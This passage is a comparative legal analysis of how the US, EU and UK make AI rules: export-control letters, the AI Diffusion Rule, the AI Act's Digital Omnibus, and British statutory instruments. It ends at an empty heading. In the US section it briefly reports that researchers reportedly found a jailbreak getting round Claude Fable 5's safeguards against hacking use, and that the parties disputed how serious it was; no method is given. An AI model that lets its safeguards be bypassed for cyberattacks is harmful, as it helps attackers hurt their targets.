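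The department routinely relies on the exemption. In September 2025 it issued an interim rule that extended its restrictions on certain foreign companies to their affiliates. That November, after a trade deal with China, it suspended the rule for a year, and when the year ended it added two more months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the notice of the second suspension, justifies the lack of public comment in one sentence that cites section 4821.

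Some checks remain. The White House still reviews significant export rules, and the department withdrew its draft on worldwide chip permits during that review. Before changing the export regulations, the President must notify two congressional committees and explain the reasons. A letter to one company doesn't change the regulations, so even that requirement arguably doesn't apply. Section 4821 also leaves the Freedom of Information Act in place, so people can still request records.

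A company that the department wants to fine is normally entitled to a formal hearing. In theory, a developer could ignore an order and contest it at that hearing, but few executives would take the risk, because a willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Claims that courts can still hear

Section 4821 doesn't mention constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar such claims. A developer could therefore still argue that the government had punished it for its speech or denied it fair procedure, as Anthropic argued when the Pentagon excluded it.

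A developer could also claim that the department had acted beyond its statutory power, but such claims rarely succeed. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency acts "in excess of its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. The D.C. Circuit had applied a similarly strict test to export controls in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). The department had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that the 2018 Act did not allow restrictions for that reason. It lost because it could not show a clear enough violation.

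This test gives the department more freedom than other agencies have had since *Loper Bright*, because that decision rested on section 706 of the APA, from which section 4821 exempts export controls. If Commerce adopts a doubtful reading of the word "export", a developer challenging it must show that it is plainly wrong, not just that another reading is better.

The 2018 Act does contain one comment requirement of its own. Section 4817 directs the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and the process must include a notice and comment period. The department may then control those technologies, including by telling a particular company that it needs a license. Section 4821 does not remove the comment requirement, because it lists only provisions of the APA.

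In a November 2018 notice, the department asked for comments on a broad list of possible emerging technologies, including AI and machine learning. It could argue that this notice covers today's AI models. A developer would answer that nobody commenting in 2018 could have discussed the abilities of a model released in 2026. This may be a developer's best statutory claim, because it relies on a specific requirement in the export law.

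### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued its first control on AI models in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was an interim final rule that divided countries into three groups. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with almost no restriction, while arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not buy them at all. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with the United States.

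The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies could not export the weights of closed models above a computing threshold to embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies from allied countries could store these weights, and only in data centers with strict security. Models whose weights were already public were exempt.

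Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports that the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, which was also the last day for comments. The public therefore had about four months to object before the main duties began, much longer than many ordinary proposals allow. Unlike the duties in a proposed rule, however, these would begin automatically unless the new administration acted.

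On May 13, two days before the deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally don't review an agency's decision not to enforce. The department said a formal repeal would follow soon, but did not issue one for 18 months. The health department, which had no such exemption, had to keep its AI duties in force until it finished repealing them.

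Leaving the Diffusion Rule in place without enforcing it confused exporters. Since November 2023, they had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so after the May 2025 announcement, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, more than a year later, the department confirmed that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig. A formal repeal would have had to specify which provisions survived.

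Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted in late June 2026 that the control on model weights also remained in the regulations but the department was not enforcing it. So when officials became worried about Anthropic's newest models that month, the department had a published rule on model weights that it had promised not to use.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

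The department instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export license. It had used one in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the letters as fairly regular in the chip trade, where they often come before public restrictions.

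Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the events leading to the Anthropic letter took about a day. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Claude Fable 5 for hacking. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or working for Anthropic.

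Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so continuing to serve Americans would have exposed the company to a violation each time it misjudged a user's nationality. It withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found a few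 minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

The legal citations in Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, were a poor match for an order this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the cited regulations covers military-intelligence uses by users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to all foreign nationals, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. Lutnick also cited the part of section 4817 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, which raises the question of why there was no comment period.

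### Remote use as an export

Even when a technology has been properly identified, export law applies only if there is an export. People who use Claude send text to a server and get text back, but the model stays on the server. The government could argue that an export occurs in one of three places.

| What the user receives | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly foreign employees who handle the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
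| Use of the model | All foreign users | The department had long said that using hosted software is not an export |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who get controlled technical information | Most answers contain none |

The first theory has the strongest legal basis. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An Anthropic engineer from India who can copy the weights has probably received the technology. But Rozenshtein notes that restricting such employees could bar some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

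The second theory fits the order best but has the least support in the department's earlier positions. The department advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. It took the same position on software that foreigners use on an American server but can't download, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An agency subject to ordinary APA review would have had to acknowledge and explain this change. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

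The department could argue that using a model can amount to acquiring it, because a competitor can distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat session a controlled release.

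Under the third theory, the model's answers are exports. Export regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so detailed instructions for building certain hacking tools might qualify. That could support a control on dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

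The department would probably have struggled to defend the whole order if a court had decided for itself what "export" means. But challenges to export controls must meet a much stricter test, which makes the outcome harder to predict. The statute gives the department broad power over exports and allows letters like this one, and a judge might hesitate to call the department's reading plainly wrong during a claimed security emergency.

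### The lawsuit and the return of the models

The first legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer that depended on Anthropic's models. It sued on June 23 and told the court that losing the models threatened its survival. It argued that no statute authorized the order, relying on the major questions doctrine and the Supreme Court's February decision against the tariffs. It also cited a provision of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that bars the government from using that law to restrict "informational materials".

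The department began to relax the order before any court ruled. In a letter reported on June 26, Lutnick said safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He attached a list of approved organizations and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Rasser, public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, which was 18 days after the first letter.

Legion then dropped its case. Its lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge answered that question, so no ruling prevents the department from sending a similar letter to another developer. A short order is difficult to test in court because the government can lift it before a judge reaches the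 main issues.

### The rule on remote use of chips

The department's next step had a firmer legal basis. The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 applies when a chip exporter knows that a data center will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries such as China. The exporter is still sending a physical product to another country, so the rule doesn't depend on treating the rental of computing power as an export.

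The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The department adds up the chips in data centers that operate as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and this method of counting.

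The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to the covered companies have until February 17 to get a license, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). That leaves the department only four weeks after comments close to revise the threshold in response to them, so operators will have to prepare applications under the current text.

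The November rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country caps and the control on model weights. It added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad now face stricter treatment. Gayed, who favors deregulation, considers the rule a large reduction in controls overall.

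The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the rule was "written by" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That is an unusual statement about a Commerce rule. Companies that object to the threshold must send their comments to Commerce, which by its own account did not write the rule.

### The voluntary framework

On June 2, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. It directed agencies to develop classified tests and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

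The White House said it had finalized the framework on August 1, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a group that opposes the concentration of presidential power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the program. On September 1 it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices for the records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

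The Freedom of Information Act protects classified material and confidential business information, so the government may be able to withhold the tests themselves and a company's results. Withholding the names of the agencies involved, the deadlines or the legal authority would be harder to justify. The Act also requires agencies to publish general rules in the Federal Register, and generally prevents them from enforcing unpublished rules against people who don't know the terms. But a developer that received the framework privately would know its terms, so this protection might not help the companies most affected.

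### Voluntary review or licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary only in name. It bases its argument on the order of events. On June 26, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

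This sequence looks much like licensing. OpenAI delayed the general release of a finished product because officials asked, and waited until they agreed. It had also just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. Lutnick's list of organizations that could use Mythos 5 went further, since the department was choosing a developer's customers by name.

The government's defenders can point to real differences from a licensing system. The June 2 order disclaims any licensing power, and OpenAI agreed to the delay, though no public evidence shows what officials would have done if it had refused. Sacks described the Anthropic order as a reluctant last resort, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The lack of such plans makes a general licensing system less likely, but it also makes Anthropic's treatment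 harder to explain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a legal fight with the company, publicly celebrated the order.

On the public evidence, the government controlled the timing of at least two major releases in the summer of 2026, and the threat of another letter gives its requests much of their force. For the companies involved, this is close to licensing, even if the government doesn't review every model. An ordinary license applicant would know the standard it had to meet and could usually appeal a refusal, but a developer that receives an informal request has no final agency action to challenge. If the developer refuses and then receives an export letter, section 4821 bars most of its claims.

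### The case for speed and secrecy

If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, officials had good reason to act quickly, because attackers could have used it for as long as Fable 5 stayed available. A public proposal would have revealed that a weakness existed, and a detailed explanation might have helped attackers find it. A private letter can also protect a company's secrets, including the design of its safeguards.

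These arguments justify an immediate order much better than they justify the lack of later review. Even the APA seldom requires public comment before an order to a single company. Section 4821 affected the June 12 letter more by preventing Anthropic from asking a court to examine the government's evidence and reasons under the ordinary test. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so the need for secrecy doesn't rule out such a review. It also doesn't explain why the government gave Anthropic no written details of a flaw it wanted the company to fix.

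Quick court review would have its own risks. Judges know little about AI security, and one who suspended the order on incomplete evidence might have restored access to a dangerous model. Within two weeks of the order, the government was satisfied that safeguards for some users were adequate, a practical result that the order's critics tend to overlook. No public evidence shows whether the letter made the models safer, or whether Anthropic would have made the same changes without it.

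Several critics of the June order agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic supports such a power if a statute sets a transparent process for using it, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review. Rasser, who works on technology at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a national security think tank, offers the most detailed proposal, in which a new agency would normally review advanced models during the 30 days before release. For an urgent threat, the agency could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and then impose temporary restrictions, but they would lapse unless it issued written findings, supported by independent testing, within 30 days. Its options would range from requiring a repair to limiting access or withdrawing the model.

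Three days is very little time to judge a model that its developer has tested for months. Rasser responds that the agency would only have to check a specific claim against results it already had from the earlier review. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff. Under Rasser's plan, the center would need much more money, and Congress would have to protect its leaders from political pressure.

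## How does EU procedure shape the rules under the AI Act?

American agencies have mostly had to regulate AI with statutes that Congress wrote for other subjects. The European Union passed a law specifically about AI in 2024, and its lawmakers wrote in much of the detail that Congress would have left to an agency. The AI Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, sets a computing threshold for the most powerful models, and fixes the dates on which companies' duties begin. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces part of this one, can change some of these details on its own, but not the dates. When it wanted to postpone the high-risk duties in 2025, it had to ask the Parliament and the Council for a new law.

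### The Commission's four tools

Without a general law like the APA, the Commission follows different steps for each tool. The times in the table exclude drafting.

| Tool | Whom the Commission consults | Who can block it | Shortest usual time | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Experts from each member state; usually the public, for four weeks | The Parliament or the Council | About four months | Yes |
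| Implementing act | A committee of member states; on important acts, usually the public for four weeks | The committee, in many cases | About a month | Yes |
| Guidelines | The AI Board, made up of member states; the public if the Commission chooses | Nobody | No minimum | No |
| Code of practice | AI developers, researchers, civil society and others | Nobody, though companies can refuse to sign | No minimum | No |

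A delegated act amends or supplements the law. The EU treaties allow this only for "non-essential elements", so the Parliament and the Council have to make the main policy choices. For example, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list within the eight areas the Act already names, such as employment and education, but adding a ninth area would require a new law.

*Article 97*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out the procedure. After consulting national experts, the Commission adopts a delegated act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Either can reject the delegated act on its own but can't edit it, whereas both houses of Congress must agree to cancel an American rule.

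An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes one draft, which sets out how the Commission would evaluate AI models, choose outside experts and conduct cases that could end in a fine. Under Article 98 of the Act, such drafts go through the examination procedure of Regulation 182/2011. A committee of national officials approves or rejects the draft by a qualified majority, which means 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Without such a majority either way, the Commission can often adopt the draft, but not if most states oppose it or if it concerns human health or safety. The Commission can take a blocked draft to an appeal committee, where member states vote again. The Parliament has no veto and can only object that the draft exceeds the Commission's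 powers.

The Commission's guidelines explain how it reads the Act. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still regards the high-risk guidelines as a strong sign of how the Commission will classify AI systems, and expects national authorities to follow them.

A code of practice describes how companies can meet duties in the Act. The main one covers general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of task. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance, which they must otherwise do some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act also let the Commission impose common rules by implementing act if no adequate code was finished by August 2, 2025 (Taylor Wessing, 2025), which gave developers a reason to help write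 one.

The Commission could originally also approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't need formal approval. National governments would have had a vote on the code as part of the approval process, but now they can only offer an opinion through the AI Board.

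### Deadlines and delivery

The Act set deadlines for much of this work, and the Commission missed several of them.

| Measure | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | Published July 10, 2025, 69 days late |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2, 2026 | Draft published May 19, 2026, 106 days late |
| Implementing act with a template for monitoring plans | February 2, 2026 | Replaced by guidance due September 2, 2027 |

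The code appeared only 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had reported in May that the European Commission then expected to publish it before August. The Commission responded to the short notice by promising that, for a year, it would assume signatories were acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. It gave up little by promising this, because it had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026.

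The delay to the high-risk guidelines was more serious. Companies were supposed to have them six months before the high-risk duties began, so they could find out whether those duties applied to their products. The Commission missed the legal deadline and then a revised date, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*. It later published a draft and took comments until June 23, 2026. By then the guidelines were almost five months late and still not final.

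The template was for the plans that companies must make to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. The Commission proposed dropping this implementing act in November 2025, and the deadline passed before lawmakers had agreed. They settled on a voluntary template, due 19 months after the original deadline. The Commission can adopt an implementing act fairly quickly when the subject is uncontroversial. It set up a scientific panel on AI this way in March 2025, seven months after the Act came into force.

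Companies can do little about a missed deadline. The EU courts can rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act, but a private party can bring such a case only over a binding act that the Commission should have addressed to it. Member states don't face that limit, and Sweden sued after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts setting criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission argued that it needed to finish an impact assessment first. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected that argument in December 2015, but the Commission did not adopt the first criteria until September 2017.

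### The Digital Omnibus

The late guidelines became part of the case for postponing the high-risk duties. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025, it argued that companies could not reasonably comply without guidance, national supervisory authorities, and harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show compliance.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for duties on listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2027 for duties on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission first wanted flexible dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). Duties on listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards or other tools were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. For regulated products, the wait would have been 12 months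 and the latest start date August 2, 2028.

That design would have let the Commission choose the dates within limits. Lawmakers instead fixed both dates at the latest the design allowed, as the technology industry group CCIA Europe had suggested. The high-risk duties will begin on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products, one year later than planned. Companies can plan around these dates, but the EU will need another law to move them if the standards are late again.

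The Council settled its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, and the Parliament settled its own on March 26. Their negotiators agreed on a text on May 7. The Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The EU published the law on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

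The EU took 247 days from proposal to publication, slightly less than the US health department took either to create its duties for predictive tools or to repeal them. But the August deadline put unusual pressure on lawmakers, and the AI Act itself had taken them more than three years.

Lawmakers also added measures that the Commission had not proposed. They banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that can predictably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. An American agency that added a ban like this to a final rule about deadlines would probably fail the logical-outgrowth test and have to reopen the rule for comment. A legislature doesn't face that test, so the EU could respond within months to a harm that had become much more visible.

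The process also gave critics a way to change the text. The Commission had proposed ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI and their duty to register certain systems they had decided were not high-risk. Data protection authorities and the consumer group BEUC opposed both changes, and lawmakers kept both duties in a weaker form. Critics achieved this by persuading politicians, since the Commission had no general duty to answer their comments.

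### Consultation and evidence

The Commission asked for evidence on its plans from September 16 to October 14, 2025, and published the proposal 36 days later. Niestadt describes the Commission's consultations as "quite brief". The public could also comment on the finished proposal, until March 3, 2026 according to the law firm Kennedys. The Council settled its position ten days after that.

The Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". Its Better Regulation rules on consultation and evidence call for an assessment when it expects major effects and has a choice of policies. The changes seem too large to be purely technical. The Commission estimated that its proposal could save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, with more than half of that coming from the change to staff training, which lawmakers then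 partly reversed. The delay also means that people rejected by a biased hiring system will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

The Commission did publish a supporting staff document, and a full assessment might have run past August 2026. The Commission was also trying to solve a real problem, since companies still lacked the standards and guidance they needed. But it had known since 2024 when the duties would begin, and it was responsible for some of the delays.

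Critics of the result disagree about what the EU should have done. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission should never have made the proposal and that it weakened safeguards before they applied. Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only bought time. Both complaints are about policy, but an impact assessment comparing a delay with a permanent change to the duties could have given each side better evidence.

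The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined similar shortcuts in three other sets of proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. In November 2025 she found that the Commission's procedural failings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations by calling the proposals urgent, without defining urgency. It gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability draft.

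The Commission agreed to record and publish its reasons for skipping steps. It also listed circumstances that could make a proposal urgent, including "political context". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (June 23, 2026) found that phrase too vague, because political leaders could use it to treat any priority as urgent. The Ombudsman also objected that the Commission might publish its evidence up to three months after a proposal, when lawmakers could already be close to finishing their work on it.

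The Ombudsman's decision did not cover the AI omnibus, which the Commission defended mainly as technical, not urgent. But one of her criticisms applies fairly directly to the omnibus. The Commission plans to rely on calls for evidence when it uses a faster procedure, as it largely did before proposing the omnibus. The Ombudsman doubts that this is enough, because people comment before they can see the Commission's preferred option. She closed the cases without a penalty because she can only make recommendations.

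### Challenging EU rules in court

A court case against the omnibus over its missing impact assessment would probably fail. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), the Court of Justice upheld a firearms law despite its lack of a full impact assessment, because lawmakers had enough other information. The Court was stricter in *Lithuania and Others v Parliament and Council* (2024). It annulled a requirement that trucks return to their home country every eight weeks, because the Parliament and the Council could not show that they had enough information to judge whether the requirement was proportionate. Lawmakers can therefore skip the formal assessment, but they need some evidence for the burdens they impose.

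Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge an EU act without showing that it harms them. Companies and citizens usually have to show that the act concerns them directly and individually, unless it is addressed to them. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a clementine importer failed this test because anyone could have entered the same trade. Most companies covered by the AI Act would fail it too, because anyone can start developing, for example, hiring software.

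Since 2009, companies have had an easier way to challenge "regulatory acts" in court. A company needs to show only that the act directly concerns it, as long as the act applies without implementing measures. The Court decided in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami v Parliament and Council* (2013) that this route doesn't cover legislation. A developer therefore has almost no way to challenge the AI Act or the omnibus directly, but it might be able to challenge a delegated act.

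The other route goes through national courts, where a company penalized by a national authority can argue that the EU rule behind the penalty is invalid. The national judge can't strike the rule down and must refer the question to the Court of Justice, which typically takes more than a year to answer. A company can't use this route if it clearly could have sued under Article 263 but missed the deadline of about two months.

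The EU courts decide for themselves what the AI Act means, much as American judges have interpreted statutes since *Loper Bright*. They defer more on complex technical judgments, which they overturn only for a "manifest error". They still check that the facts are accurate, that the institution examined the relevant evidence carefully, and that the evidence can support the conclusion. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk. That precedent would help the Commission defend a precautionary rule on AI.

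Rules can still fail this test. A delegated act that became law in 2020 classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the EU's scientific experts had used an unsuitable particle density to calculate how heavily the powder loaded the lungs of test animals. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. A similar mistake in measuring the abilities of AI models could lead a court to annul a threshold, but the pigment companies waited more than five years for the final ruling.

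Guidelines are harder to challenge in court than binding rules. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice held that even a member state could not seek annulment of a Commission recommendation on online gambling, because the recommendation was not binding. In *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), it accepted that a national court may ask it whether nonbinding guidelines are valid. A company that disagrees with the high-risk guidelines would therefore usually have to wait for a dispute in a national court. Published guidelines restrict the Commission to some extent, because EU courts have held that an institution can't depart from its own published rules without good reason.

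The general-purpose code would be even harder for a developer to challenge, because signing it is voluntary. A developer may still sign to avoid closer scrutiny, just as an American company may follow agency guidance for that reason. If the Commission fines a developer for breaching the Act, the developer can challenge that decision directly, and the Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

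### A new compute threshold in both systems

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that make it a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents. If smaller models became dangerous and the Commission wanted to lower the threshold to 10²⁴, it could do so by delegated act under Article 51(3), which allows changes to keep up with advances such as better algorithms. The table compares that change with the same change by the Commerce Department, assuming Congress had let the department set the threshold by regulation.

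| | Commerce Department | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments | Usually at least 30 days | Usually four weeks |
| Duty to answer them | Yes, if significant | No general duty |
| Political veto | Congress, with the President's signature or a veto override | The Parliament or the Council alone |
| Developer's deadline to sue | Generally six years from its injury | About two months from publication |
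| Test of technical reasons | Arbitrary-and-capricious review | Manifest error |
| Suspension during the case | Unrecoverable compliance costs can be enough | Financial loss is seldom enough |
| If the developer wins | The court usually removes the rule for everyone, but the Supreme Court may limit this | The court annuls the act for everyone |

The Commission must by law take at least about four months, or seven if the Parliament or the Council asks for more time. This is roughly similar to the 120 to 300 days of required waits for a major American rule. Compared with an American agency, the Commission would probably save the most time after comments close, because it doesn't have to prepare a detailed public answer to each serious objection.

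A developer whose model used 3 × 10²⁴ operations would have a decent argument for suing the Commission directly, because the new threshold would require it to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission might reply that the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption and, if the Commission rejects its argument, challenge the rejection. The courts would have to decide whether the rejection counts as an implementing measure, which would prevent the developer from suing directly over the threshold. Because it would have only about two months to sue, a cautious developer would probably file immediately.

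The developer's arguments would also differ. In the United States, it could argue that the department had left an objection unanswered in the published rule, as the challengers did in *Ohio v. EPA*. In the EU, it would have to show that the Commission had overlooked important evidence or reached a conclusion the evidence could not support. The Commission must give reasons for a delegated act, but courts accept fairly general reasons for an act that applies to a whole industry.

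If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ instead, a research group with evidence that smaller models were dangerous could submit it during the four-week comment period. The Commission could adopt the act without answering, and the group would almost certainly lack standing to sue. The group would have to persuade a government to sue, or persuade the Council or at least 361 of the Parliament's 720 members to reject the act, normally within three months.

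## How does UK procedure shape AI rules?

British ministers can often make a binding rule faster than the European Commission or an American agency. If an Act of Parliament required developers to report large training runs and let a minister set the threshold, the minister could lower the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ by signing an instrument and presenting it to Parliament, and the change would typically take effect 21 days later. But Parliament has passed no such Act, and British ministers have no power to impose most of what governments want from developers of the most powerful models.

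### Statutory instruments

The Act that gives a minister power to make an instrument also sets the procedure the instrument must follow in Parliament. "Laying" an instrument means formally presenting it to Parliament.

| Procedure | When the rule takes effect | What Parliament can do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | On a date the minister chooses, by convention at least 21 days after laying | Either House can annul it within 40 days |
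| Affirmative | After both Houses approve a draft | Either House can refuse |
| Made affirmative | At once | It lapses unless both Houses approve it, usually within 28 or 40 days |

Most instruments follow the negative procedure, and Parliament never debates many of them. The made affirmative procedure resembles an American interim final rule. England's first COVID-19 lockdown became law this way on March 26, 2020, and the House of Commons did not debate it until May 4.

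Parliament almost never rejects an instrument. The Hansard Society, a research charity, counted fewer than 20 rejections among about 170,000 instruments between 1950 and the mid-2010s. The Commons last rejected one in 1979. These figures somewhat understate Parliament's influence, because ministers sometimes back down before Parliament rejects an instrument. In 2015, the House of Lords voted to delay cuts to tax credits, and the government dropped the cuts. But members can't normally amend an instrument, so they have to accept a flawed rule or reject it entirely.

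Some Acts also give ministers powers to amend Acts of Parliament by statutory instrument. Lawyers call these Henry VIII powers, because in 1539 Parliament gave that king's proclamations the force of law.

### Consultation and the Gunning principles

British ministers must consult the public if the relevant Act requires it, if they have promised to, or if they have an established practice of doing so. Occasionally a court finds that failing to consult would be too unfair even when none of these applies. In 2007 a judge ruled against the government's decision to support new nuclear power stations because ministers had promised "the fullest public consultation" and had not provided it.

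A public body that does consult must do so fairly, even if it had no duty to start. The courts use four tests, called the Gunning principles after a 1985 dispute over school closures in London:

1. Officials must consult while they could still change their minds.
2. They must give enough reasons and information for people to respond intelligently.
3. They must allow enough time.
4. They must conscientiously take the responses into account.

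The second principle can require substantial disclosure. In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), NICE, which assesses medicines for the National Health Service, had given a drug company a locked version of the spreadsheet behind its cost estimates. The Court of Appeal held that the company needed a working version to test the assumptions. A developer could use the same argument to get the calculations behind a computing threshold.

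The fourth principle is less demanding than American law because officials must consider serious objections but usually don't have to publish an answer to each one. The argument that stopped the EPA's ozone plan relied on a single unanswered comment, so a similar argument would be much harder to win in Britain.

### Judicial review

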